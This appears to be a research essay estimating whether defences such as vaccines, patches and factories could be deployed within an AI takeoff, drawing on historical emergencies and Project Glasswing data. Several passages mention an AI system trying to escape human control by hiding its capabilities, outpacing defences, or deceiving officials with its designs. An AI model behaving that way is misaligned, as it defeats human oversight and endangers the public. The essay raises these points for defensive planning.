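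| Conditions | The agreement is sustainable until |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | month 18.9 |
| Both countries also do matching, verified safety research | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | not sustainable from the start |

Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the decimals mean little. The example assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and an agreement that also limited new chips would slow that growth. If the trailing country had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of twelve, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

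Gan applies the model to Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts, and restart in 2040. A five-year pause is longer than any in the table, so it would need cheaper monitoring, limits on chips or some other change in the terms. The six years between agreement and pause would be enough for most of the verification work estimated above. But in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, AI could match the top human experts before 2028, at least a year before the agreement in Plan A.

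## Why were some efforts fast, and are the famous ones typical?

Controllers cleared US airspace in under five hours because they already had a plan, radar and legal authority. Uganda started a vaccine trial in four days with doses it had stored since 2022. Both had a large head start, meaning research, products, factories or trained people that existed before the decision to act. A head start fits more cases than any other explanation for speed, and the Covid vaccines offer the best chance to measure its effect.

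### The years before the eleven months

A Covid vaccine trains the immune system to recognise the spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells. The spike changes shape as the virus enters, and antibodies that fit only the later shape don't block infection. Scientists learned a similar lesson from a 1960s vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which infects the lungs. The vaccine made the disease worse in children, and NIH's *That Record-Breaking Sprint to Create a COVID-19 Vaccine* describes how Barney Graham worked out why. He and Jason McLellan found the shape the equivalent RSV protein has before the virus enters a cell, then turned to coronaviruses.

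By 2020 Graham's group had already shown, in the coronavirus that causes MERS, a rare but deadly disease, that swapping two of the spike's building blocks holds it in its early shape. In *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*, Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020) report that they made the same two changes to the new virus's spike on a computer, without further experiments, within 24 hours of seeing its sequence. Production for the first human trial began within five days.

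That was possible because the vaccine used mRNA, genetic instructions from which the body's cells make the spike. Manufacturers can make a new mRNA vaccine in weeks, while preparing the cells and protein for a trial of a conventional protein vaccine typically takes more than a year. Also, NIH and Moderna were already preparing to test an mRNA vaccine against another virus, Nipah.

*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) dates the main steps in mRNA research. The table combines some of these steps with later starting points.

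| Clock starts at | Time until the first US dose outside trials, December 2020 |
|---|---|
| First test of an mRNA vaccine in mice, 1993 | about 27 years |
| Modified mRNA that avoids a violent immune reaction, 2005 | about 15 years |
| First human trial of an mRNA vaccine (against rabies), 2013 | about 7 years |
| Kizzmekia Corbett joins NIH's coronavirus work, 2014 | about 6 years |
| Sequence of the Covid virus, January 2020 | 11 months |
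| Operation Warp Speed, May 2020 | 7 months |

Eleven months is a fair estimate for a government that already has a working method and needs to adapt it. If nobody has found a method, six or seven years is a better estimate, though even that may be optimistic. Such long waits are common. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls that a technique he helped invent in 1985 to let robots map their surroundings took about thirty years to start becoming practical.

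Counting from 1993 does exaggerate the preparation, because few people worked on mRNA vaccines for much of that time. Lalani's group found that the American government spent $337 million before 2020 on research and development directly related to the vaccines, then $31.6 billion by March 2022, mostly on buying doses. Preparation therefore took about 97% of the time since 1993 and 1% of the money. The $337 million excludes private and foreign spending, as well as $5.9 billion for less closely related research. Still, the early work cost much less than the emergency response, and it is hard to see how spending more in 2020 could have replaced it.

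Three other vaccines help separate the effect of the head start from that of the emergency.

| Virus | Promising design in hand? | Emergency effort? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid | yes | yes | vaccine in 11 months |
| RSV | yes, from the same research | no | the usual 7–10 years of development |
| MERS | yes, and it protected mice | no | no vaccine yet |
| HIV | no | decades of heavy funding | repeated failures despite $15 billion |

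The RSV comparison comes from Physics Today's *R&D on today's coronavirus vaccines started in 2013*. MERS is more striking, because NIH had practised on it. According to *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine elicits robust and protective neutralizing*, the virus kills over 30% of known patients, but it causes only scattered outbreaks. A vaccine therefore has a small market and few infections to test it against. HIV is also a harder target than the others, since it mutates quickly and attacks the immune system. Four cases are too few to be sure, but they suggest that the Covid vaccines needed both the head start and the emergency.

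### A head start on the slowest step

Nearly every technology has a long history, so anyone looking back can find a head start in slow projects as well as fast ones. What matters is whether the head start covers the slowest step. Factories had been making artillery shells for a century, but nobody had made the newer shell on the machines that the Army bought for Mesquite. At Wilhelmshaven, by contrast, the leased ship already carried the hardest part of a gas terminal.

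Sometimes that step is paperwork. The record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing describes a request from American forces in Afghanistan for software to analyse intelligence. Thirty units and agencies already used the software, but three months later the request had not reached Washington.

Head starts also shrink over time, as the Pentagon found when it tried to buy Stinger missiles again. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* warns that American cuts to vaccine research funding, if they last, will harm readiness for an influenza pandemic.

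The atomic bomb is the hardest case to explain by a head start. Physicists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, and America had almost no industry for making bomb material when Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants four years later. The first test came 31 months after that, so something besides a head start must explain much of the speed.

### Money, leaders, waivers and deadlines

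General Groves moved fast partly because he spent heavily on several unproven methods at once. Operation Warp Speed and the British ventilator challenge did much the same, and *mRNA and Next-Generation Vaccine Platforms for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness* credits early manufacturing and parallel work with shortening Covid vaccine development. Early money helps most when it backs different designs, but the Army did not fund different designs at Mesquite.

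Parallel work can't shorten a step that has to take a certain time. The Serum Institute's early doses of the Oxford vaccine against Bundibugyo virus will be useful immediately if the vaccine works, but they can't speed up the trial.

The evidence that having a single accountable leader speeds things up is weaker. The Pentagon lacked one for urgent purchases, and in 2011 GAO counted at least 31 bodies managing them. But a powerful leader can slow things down, as Jesse Jones did with synthetic rubber and the head of the Marine Corps did with mine-resistant trucks. In a 2012 audit, GAO found that even the agency the Pentagon had created to counter roadside bombs took longer than other sponsors to reach a contract. Its projects may have been harder, though.

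Waiving procedure saved time at Wilhelmshaven, but it can also let something useless through. In 2010 GAO described one urgent purchase that had been in the field for 18 months without meeting the troops' needs. The process had no formal way to report the problem. Anyone who timed the purchase only to first use would have counted it as a success.

Deadlines seem to help when extra effort can shorten the work. The TSA hired its screeners on time but needed longer for explosives checks at some airports. The machines at Mesquite still did not work after repeated deadlines.

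These explanations are hard to separate because several usually applied to the fastest programmes. A head start has the best support. Early spending on several designs comes second, mainly because it helps to explain how quickly the atomic bomb was developed. This ranking loosely fits GAO's review of 23 urgent military cases, where the main obstacles included funding and technical maturity, but also training.

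### Famous projects and ordinary ones

The businessman Patrick Collison keeps a well-known online list of ambitious projects that people completed quickly. Its 24 main entries include the Alaska Highway, 1,700 miles of road built in 234 days, and Apollo 8, which launched 134 days after NASA decided to send it to the Moon. The list is good evidence that people can work this fast, but it can't show how often they do, because Collison chose the projects for their speed. He includes a few slow ones for contrast, such as a San Francisco bus lane that took about 7,600 days.

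Many of the listed times also count from a late starting point. Apollo 8's 134 days began seven years after President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing, by which time the rocket and spacecraft already existed. The Empire State Building's 410 days cover only construction. Collison notes that a disproportionate share of the infrastructure projects date from before 1970, which makes them a doubtful guide to how fast anyone could build today.

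For a less selective view, researchers often turn to a database that Bent Flyvbjerg, a specialist in large projects, and his colleagues have built up over decades. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), he summed up the record as an "iron law": over budget, over time, over and over again. His co-author Dan Gardner (2023), in *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner*, gave figures from more than 16,000 projects, and Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) has a later version:

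| Projects that met their targets for | Share |
|---|---|
| budget | 50% |
| budget and schedule | 8% |
| budget, schedule and benefits | 0.5% |

Even if only 8% of the projects in the larger database finished on budget and on time, that would be about 1,760 projects, more than seventy times as many as Collison lists.

The table does not give the share of all projects that finished on time, regardless of cost. Among projects that kept to budget, 8 out of 50, or 16%, were also on time. If projects that overspent were no more punctual, at most 16% of all projects finished on time. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) found that 80% of 249 hydroelectric dams were late, with a median overrun of 27% and an average of 42%. Such overruns would turn a twelve-month plan into 15 months at the median and 17 on average, too late for a one-year defence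 window.

Dams are rarely built in emergencies, but urgency does not seem to prevent delays. Most of the urgent military projects in GAO's 2012 audit were also behind their original schedule estimates.

A late project can still be fast. The 2009 influenza vaccine fell far behind official projections but reached its first users in four and a half months. Most Y2K repairs, by contrast, finished on time but took years. *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* (Välilä, 2024) makes a similar point about costs and benefits. It argues that the database measures how wrong the forecasts were, which does not establish whether the projects were worth building. Outsiders also can't freely access the database. Here it is mainly useful for correcting optimistic plans, and much less useful for estimating how fast a determined government could go.

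To get a fair sample, researchers could list every emergency programme that several governments approved over some period, including those later cancelled, and follow each one to first use and a stated level of coverage. They would need to keep unfinished programmes in the count, check whether each defence worked, and record each programme's head start before they knew how it turned out. GAO's 2012 audit comes closest, but it covered only one country's military, and only those needs that officials already thought they could meet within two years.

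### How an AI threat would differ

Alexander Budzier, who works on the same data as Flyvbjerg, told the Project Management Institute that the biggest warning sign of a cost overrun is a team calling its project unique. Such teams stop learning from earlier projects. People thinking about AI could make the same mistake if they dismiss comparisons with past emergencies without specifying how AI differs.

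Most past threats did not adapt to the defence. The Y2K flaw stayed the same while programmers repaired it. The virus that causes Covid did change, and *A high-throughput response to the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* describes work on updated boosters and new drugs in response. But a virus changes by random mutation and selection. Insurgents in Iraq are a closer parallel to an AI system, since they studied the new armoured Humvee and found a way round it in less than a year. An AI system might do this much faster, perhaps by having many copies test different attacks at once. If it needs three months to get round a defence that takes twelve to install, the defence will be out of date before it is complete, and even accurate figures for past deployment times will be of little use.

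People also knew in advance when some past threats would arrive. The year 2000 had a fixed date, and the vaccine makers of 1976 knew roughly when the next influenza season would start. Nobody knows when an AI takeoff would start, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved several years later and then earlier again within about a year. This makes it hard to know when to begin a defence that takes two years to deploy. The difference matters less for comparisons with Covid or the September 11 attacks, whose timing was also unknown in advance.

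By the time governments acted, the danger was usually visible to everyone. People watched the attacks on New York on television and saw hospitals fill in 2020. But the first signs of a takeoff might appear only inside an AI company. Anthropic has already kept much of METR's evidence about the company's faster progress from the public. An AI system trying to escape human control would also have a reason to hide what it could do. As with SolarWinds, being able to switch a system off quickly would not help until somebody noticed the danger.

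All three differences make the historical record look too optimistic as a guide to AI.

### Were past efforts as fast as possible?

One reply is that past mobilisations rarely used everything available, so they don't show how fast a deployment could be. By the end of 2020 the American government had committed about $13 billion to Operation Warp Speed, roughly 0.06% of a year's national output. Regulators did not use trials that deliberately infected volunteers. Western governments have tried to make more shells for Ukraine without putting their economies on a war footing. A government that believed it had a year to prevent a catastrophe could spend far more and accept far greater risks.

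This is a good objection to treating the record as a limit on how fast defences can be deployed, especially where the delay came from money, contracts or permission. It is weaker where more money couldn't easily have reduced the delay. The United States was devoting around two-fifths of its output to the war by 1944, and the atomic bomb still took 31 months. More money could not have shortened the safety monitoring in Pfizer's vaccine trial either.

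The reply also doesn't show that governments would use those resources. They usually held back for reasons such as cost, safety or doubts about the threat, and those reasons would probably apply to AI too, particularly if only specialists could see the warning. The record may therefore be better for predicting what governments will do than for estimating their capabilities.

Vaccine planners aim to beat their record. According to *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world*, the United States set a goal of designing, testing and reviewing a vaccine within 100 days of a pandemic declaration, with enough doses for the country by day 130 and for the world by day 200. But *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing*, which sets out CEPI's approach to production, says developers can meet a 100-day target only if they are ready to carry out plans they have already simulated. Much of the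 extra speed would therefore come from preparation before the pandemic.

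## How much could AI itself shorten these times?

In nearly all the emergencies described so far, people did the thinking. During a takeoff, defenders would have increasingly capable AI to write patches, design vaccines, compare suppliers and plan factories. If AI can fit ten years of AI research into one, it might do the same for defensive work, and the historical times would then be much too long as estimates. How much AI could shorten them depends on how much of each schedule is thinking.

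### The part that stays slow

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a calculation that the processors can share. The same arithmetic, now called Amdahl's law, applies to any schedule. Let *f* be the share of the schedule that consists of thinking work, and suppose AI does that work *s* times as fast. Then

new time ÷ old time = (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*.

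The first term is the part AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for concrete to set. The new time can't fall below 1 − *f* times the old one, however large *s* becomes.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two projects would each take 20 months without AI. One is a software project, where thinking takes 90% of the time and a cautious release to users takes the rest. The other is a factory, where thinking takes 20% of the time and building, deliveries and installation take 80%.

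| Speed of thinking work | Software project | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 20 months | 20 months |
| 10 times faster | 3.8 months | 16.4 months |
| 100 times faster | 2.2 months | 16.0 months |
| Instant | 2 months | 16 months |

If the thinking were done ten times as fast, the software project would fit easily into a one-year defence window. The factory would take four months longer than that window even if the thinking took no time.

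The formula assumes that one task follows another. If tasks run in parallel, faster thinking shortens the total time only when that thinking is on the critical path. AI that designs a building in a day saves no time if construction still can't start until the site has a power connection.

Past emergencies differed greatly in how much time went on thinking, which AI might speed up. NIH scientists designed the spike protein for their Covid vaccine within a day of seeing the virus's sequence, so faster design would barely have changed the eleven months to first use. AI looks more likely to save time on urgent military purchases. In GAO's 2012 audit, off-the-shelf products took a median of 13.5 months to reach the field, about 9.5 of them before anyone signed a contract. If AI made the work before the contract ten times as fast, the products would reach the field in about five months. But much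 of the 9.5 months went on waiting for money or for officials to agree, and someone with the authority would still have to sign any contract that AI drafted.

### Project Glasswing

Repairing software should suit AI better than almost any other defence, because nearly all the work before installation is thinking done on a computer. The best-measured test so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair the software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers.

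According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), several of the project's partners said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before, and together the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about the first month.

Progress on repairs is harder to see because outsiders can't count what partners fix in their own products, but Anthropic (2026) maintains a public dashboard for open-source software. The table compares the dashboard's figures for 2 November with figures for 22 May from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

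| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 | 3 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that the AI has found but nobody has checked. Anthropic sends candidates to one of six outside security firms, whose staff reproduce the problem, decide whether it is real and how serious it is, and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers unchecked, often because the maintainers had asked for them. "Patched upstream" means that the maintainers have released a fix. Organisations then take weeks or months to install it, even when attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

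Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about 17% of the total. Skipping the review would have been risky, because maintainers were already receiving a great many worthless AI-written reports, and a false report takes far less time to generate than to disprove.

The queue has been getting longer. In June, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, calculated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidates at the early pace. By November, reporting the remaining candidates would have taken more than four years at the average pace since May, though many of them would turn out to be duplicates or false alarms.

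The table suggests that the maintainers' own work is at least as tight a limit. By May, some had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Between May and November, the company sent them about 21 reports a day and recorded about three patches a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws they had not patched, although some of those reports are wrong or too minor to need a fix.

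The 12% share patched by November understates how fast maintainers worked, because many of the reports were recent. But even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched less than 40% of those flaws in over five months. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably covers only the flaws patched by then, 75 of the 530 serious ones reported, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

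In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends AI findings straight to projects that sign up, without going through the reviewers. The projects' maintainers have to check the findings instead.

The time this saves depends on how good the reports are, and the early evidence is mixed. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which security specialists assessed 97 serious findings from an early version. By Anthropic's account, 85 were fit to report, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

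The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a worse experience. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), he judged that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor. A report can describe a real bug that nobody could use in an attack, and recognising this often takes someone who knows the program well. The AI also tends to overstate how severe its findings are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

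### 629 fixes or 217?

Garrity is a persistent critic of the project. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, and said this looked like "a staggering failure".

Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, marks 217 as "fixed". Its dashboard counts all reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, and that total is 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, treats the 217 as part of the 629. According to Poireault, the ledger lists another 4,866 findings as reported to maintainers but not fixed, and the other 412 patched flaws are probably among them.

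Part of the gap may be deliberate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the ledger does not name a finding's project until its disclosure window closes. Anthropic generally publishes the details about 45 days after a patch, so that users can install it before attackers learn them. But the dashboard showed 421 patches in early September. If Anthropic had published those after 45 days and marked them as fixed, the ledger would have shown at least 421 fixes by 2 November. Either the company is withholding many details for longer or it is not keeping the ledger up to date.

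For judging speed, 629 is the better figure, because a flaw is fixed when the patch comes out, even if the ledger doesn't show it. The dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 over roughly the period in which Garrity counted 15. He has also counted 442 public vulnerability records that credit Anthropic, which also suggests that 217 is too low. But outsiders can't check most of the 629. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier similarly objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without the details (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

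Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. The percentage covers only the findings the outside firms reviewed, and it counts as real both duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Although it is a reasonable measure of how often the AI is right about the code, it is a poor guide to how many useful repairs will follow.

The dispute makes less difference to defence than it might seem, because maintainers were far behind the AI on both counts. They had patched 12% of the reported flaws on one count and 4% on the other. Neither count includes the repairs that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners made privately to their own products, so the project as a whole probably fixed many more flaws. Neither measures how many computers have the patches.

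### Repairs by people who own the code

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed flaws much faster than most open-source projects. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that a single release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 flaws that the AI model had found. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in all of April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

The work began in February, after Anthropic sent Mozilla a first batch of flaws, and lasted about two months, until Firefox 150 came out on 21 April. The engineers started with an earlier model and used Mythos Preview for only part of that time. More than 100 people contributed code to the whole effort, which included flaws that Mozilla found in other ways, so dividing the 271 fixes among them would understate what each person did. Still, Mozilla needed a large staff and "long days" to keep up with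 what the AI found.

Unlike a typical volunteer project, Mozilla already had paid engineers who knew the code, an automated system for testing the browser, and the authority to decide what went into the next release. Companies that repair their own software have similar advantages. Anthropic reports that customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and it attributes the speed largely to customers fixing their own code.

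With AI help, even one person can fix flaws quickly. The programmer who maintains radare2, a tool for analysing other programs, received 372 reports from OSS Scanner and noticed no false positives. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) recounts that an employer allowed a couple of weeks for the repairs, and that about 200 flaws were gone after four days. At the average pace shown on Anthropic's dashboard, the maintainers of all the other projects together would have needed two months to release that many patches.

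The reports came with suggested patches, but these often needed reworking. Some fixed a symptom but not its cause, and some missed similar bugs nearby. Searching for similar bugs turned the 372 reports into about 1,500 findings, including duplicates. AI therefore sped up repairs but also added to the number needed.

Both cases suggest that the shortage is mostly of people with the time and knowledge to judge a fix. A government could relieve it fairly cheaply by paying maintainers before a crisis. Relieving it during a crisis would be harder, because newly hired programmers need time to learn the program.

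### Eleven days of writing, three months of waiting

AI has also begun to rewrite whole programs, which might let defenders replace fragile old software instead of patching it indefinitely. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used AI to translate about 535,000 lines of its code from Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Bun (2026) discloses that Anthropic owns the project and that Sumner used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the work. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026), a sceptical account, dates the rewrite to 3 to 14 May and puts the AI bill at $165,000.

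| Step | Date | Days since the work began |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite begins | 3 May | 0 |
| New code joins the main version | 14 May | 11 |
| In use inside Anthropic's Claude Code | 17 June | 45 |
| Still no stable public release | 17 August | 106 |

Willison (2026) checked a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the Rust version of Bun running inside it (*Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*). That counts as first use, on a very large number of machines. Ordinary users of Bun had to wait longer for a version that its developers considered stable. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists several missed release dates, from 7 July onwards.

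The translation took 11 of the 106 days from the start of the work to 17 August, so writing the code instantly would have saved only those 11 days. The translation didn't cause all of the delay, because the developers were also fixing thousands of other problems for the same release. But producing the code clearly took them much less time than getting it ready for everyone.

### Could much better AI shorten the rest?

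Today's AI is still worse than people at many of these tasks. Someone who expects a fast takeoff could reasonably reply that far more capable AI would also shorten trials, approvals and construction, so AI could speed up more of the schedule than it can now.

AI could most plausibly shorten approvals. Britain's medical regulator dealt with new ventilators in weeks instead of the usual 18 to 24 months, without advanced AI, so much of the normal time was not essential. AI could read an application overnight and find its errors. Trust is the harder problem, because if the danger is an AI system that might deceive people, officials have good reason to doubt a patch or vaccine design from such a system, and checking it properly takes time. They could ask a second AI system to check it, but that helps only if they have grounds to trust the second system, which researchers would need to establish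 before the emergency.

AI could choose vaccine designs that are more likely to work, so that fewer trials fail. But trials would still have to wait for volunteers to catch the disease and for side effects to appear, which can take two months. Regulators might accept an AI prediction in place of some of that evidence, much as CEPI's plan would use antibody levels in place of proof that a vaccine protects people. They would probably want to see the AI predict the results of many trials correctly first, though. Some of that testing might use past vaccines, if the AI had not already learned their results in training.

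Some delays that looked physical were engineering mistakes. The machines at the Mesquite shell factory had been designed for an older shell, and dirty cooling oil stopped the first magnets at Oak Ridge. Better engineers, human or AI, might have prevented both. AI might also find a plan that needs less construction, as Germany did when it leased a ship instead of waiting for a gas terminal on land. Amdahl's law applies to a fixed plan, so it doesn't limit how much time a better plan could save. The chance of finding a better plan is probably the best reason to think the historical times are too pessimistic. It helps less when the slow item has no substitute. A large transformer needs special steel and skilled workers to wind its coils, and using robots for the winding would mean building the robots first.

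The most capable AI would also arrive late in the takeoff. Suppose building the factory in the first example takes no thinking time but still takes 16 months of physical work, and builders start on the first day of a one-year takeoff. If AI that can double the speed of building arrives after six months, the remaining ten months of work take five, and the factory opens after 11 months. If that AI arrives after nine months, the factory opens after 12.5 months, about two weeks after the takeoff ends. If the builders wait for that AI before they start, the factory opens after 14 months even if the AI arrives after six.

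## Which defences could be finished before a takeoff ends?

Nobody has measured how much AI can shorten a vaccine trial or the construction of a factory, so the best guide is still how long such work took without much help from AI. The table compares the earlier cases. Its last two columns give the shortest of four windows (three months, one year, three years or a decade) in which past efforts reached first use and wide coverage, respectively.

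| Defence | First use | Wide coverage | Main bottleneck | Window for first use | Window for wide coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping something already in use | minutes to days | under 5 hours (US flights) | authority, and knowing where it is | 3 months | 3 months |
| Software patch | same day to 17 days | 2 months for about nine-tenths of popular websites | owners who patch late or never | 3 months | 3 months for most machines, over a decade for all |
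| Change to the design of most software | no clear date | 3 years (Y2K) to 11 years (new encryption, planned) | finding and testing every use | – | 3 years at best |
| Vaccine already in stock | 4 days (Uganda's trial) | weeks (one city) | doses that match the disease | 3 months | 3 months for one city |
| Influenza vaccine for a new strain | 3–5½ months | 6–8 months | production | 1 year | 1 year |
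| New vaccine, known method | 11 months | 15 months (half of US adults, one dose) | trials, then production | 1 year | 3 years |
| New vaccine, no known method | 6–7 years or more | later still | research | a decade, if at all | a decade, if at all |
| Urgently needed equipment | 1–28 months | 4–28 months | contracts, then production | 1 year for about a third of projects | 3 years |
| New airport security | no clear date | 12–17 months | hiring, design, installation | – | 1 year for staff, 3 for equipment |
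| New factory or industry | 5 to over 40 months | 31 months to about 6 years | whichever part arrives last | 3 years, with exceptions | 3 years at best |
| Controls built into AI chips | 1½–4 years (estimate) | 5½–8 years (estimate) | research, then replacing old chips | 3 years at best | a decade |

Most of these times start at the decision to act. For patches, the time to first use starts when the flaw is discovered, and the time to coverage starts when the fix is released. The times for a new vaccine start at the release of the virus's genetic sequence, and the eleven years for encryption start at the publication of the standards.

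A three-month takeoff would leave time to shut systems down, patch computers whose owners are careful about updates, and distribute supplies that were already stockpiled. It would be too short for almost any defence that still had to be designed or manufactured.

In a year, a government could also get the first doses of a new vaccine, a new influenza vaccine for most people who wanted it, and about a third of the equipment in the Pentagon's urgent projects. But it took 15 months for half of American adults to get a first Covid dose. Three years would be enough for most of the other defences in the table, provided nobody had to invent a method or create an industry whose parts were hard to get. A decade would be enough for nearly everything except an invention that was never made and the last few unpatched machines.

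The table understates how long defences usually take, because several of its times come from one or two famous successes. It also treats each defence separately, but protecting something important usually takes several. A power company might patch its control software in two months and still wait more than two years for spare transformers. If it needs both to survive an attack, it won't be safe until the transformers arrive.

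### The odds for an urgent project

Deployment and takeoff times both vary so much that comparing typical times can be misleading. The median urgent military project took between 13 and 18 months to reach first use. Lifland's December 2025 odds imply a median of about 28 months from AC (AI that can replace a leading company's coding staff) to superintelligence. On those figures, a typical project started at AC would finish about a year before superintelligence. But a slow project could coincide with a fast takeoff and finish too late, and the chance of that is easy to estimate.

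The calculation needs two distributions. The first is GAO's data on times to first use for 30 projects. The second is a forecast by Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who gave a 30% chance that the step from AC to superintelligence (ASI) would take less than one year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three.

Those two odds leave gaps, and the simplest way to fill them is with straight lines. The chance that the takeoff is still going after *t* months is then

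1 − 0.30 × *t*/12 for the first year, and

0.70 − 0.30 × (*t* − 12)/24 for the next two.

For example, a project that takes 15.5 months has a 0.70 − 0.30 × 3.5/24, or about 66%, chance of reaching first use before ASI arrives, if work starts on the day AC arrives. The next table repeats this calculation for every group of projects, using the middle of each range, and 27.5 months for the slowest four because they took 27 or 28 months.

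| Months to first use | Projects | Month used | Chance the takeoff lasts longer | Expected number in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 3 | 3 | 93% | 2.8 |
| 7–12 | 8 | 9.5 | 76% | 6.1 |
| 13–18 | 8 | 15.5 | 66% | 5.2 |
| 19–24 | 7 | 21.5 | 58% | 4.1 |
| More than 24 | 4 | 27.5 | 51% | 2.0 |
| Total | 30 | | | 20.2 |

On average, 20.2 of the 30 projects would reach first use in time, which is 67%, or about two-thirds.

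If work started a year after AC arrived, every project would need the takeoff to last twelve months longer. Repeating the calculation with 15, 21.5, 27.5, 33.5 and 39.5 months gives 50%. The 39.5-month figure requires extending the line a few months past the three years that Lifland's odds cover. Each month of delay lowers the result by about 1.4 percentage points. A year is not an unusually long delay, since Marines in Iraq waited 21 months from their first request for mine-resistant trucks to the first contract.

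Lifland gave those odds before evidence of faster AI progress appeared in November 2026. The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues are for the dates of other milestones, so they don't convert directly into new odds for AC to ASI. As an illustration, suppose a takeoff has a 50% chance of lasting under one year and an 80% chance of lasting under three. The first figure matches Kokotajlo's February median of about one year.

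| Work starts | Lifland's December 2025 odds | Shorter odds |
|---|---|---|
| One year before AC | 88% | 80% |
| The day AC arrives | 67% | 50% |
| One year after AC | 50% | 30% |

Under the forecast with the shorter odds, a project that started on the day AC arrived would have an even chance of finishing before the takeoff ended. Starting a year before AC arrived would change that chance by more than the difference between the two forecasts.

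Assuming a fixed takeoff length gives a rough check on how many projects would be ready in time. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff lasts one year, and 11 of the 30 projects (37%) would reach first use within it. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029, and 19 of the 30 projects (63%) would reach first use before it ended. By July they thought 75% was more accurate, which would shorten the takeoff to 16 months.

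### What the calculation assumes

The 67% depends little on where each project falls within its range. It would be 71% if every project took the shortest time in its range, and 63% if every project took the longest.

The sum depends on three other assumptions that matter more: that the Joint Staff's approval of a need is equivalent to a funded decision, that the nine unfinished projects will finish on their expected dates, and that the 30 projects are typical of the defences people would need against AI. The 67% figure is too high for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

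The calculation also assumes that the length of a project is unrelated to the length of the takeoff. A fast takeoff could shorten a project, because better AI would arrive sooner and might help to finish it, or lengthen it, because officials would face several new dangers at once. A delay between AC and the start of work has the same effect whether it is caused by secrecy at an AI company or by slow politics.

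Most importantly, the 67% is the chance of first use, which may protect very few people. The mine-resistant trucks show how much this matters.

| Trucks in service | Months after the contracts | Lifland's December 2025 odds | Shorter odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First few | 5 | 88% | 79% |
| 5,000 | 17 | 64% | 44% |
| About 12,100 | 28 | 50% | 30% |

The same programme could therefore be likely to succeed or likely to fail, depending on how many trucks the troops needed. Delivering only half the trucks would still protect the crews who got them, but patching might protect nobody if it were only half finished.

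### When a defence stops working

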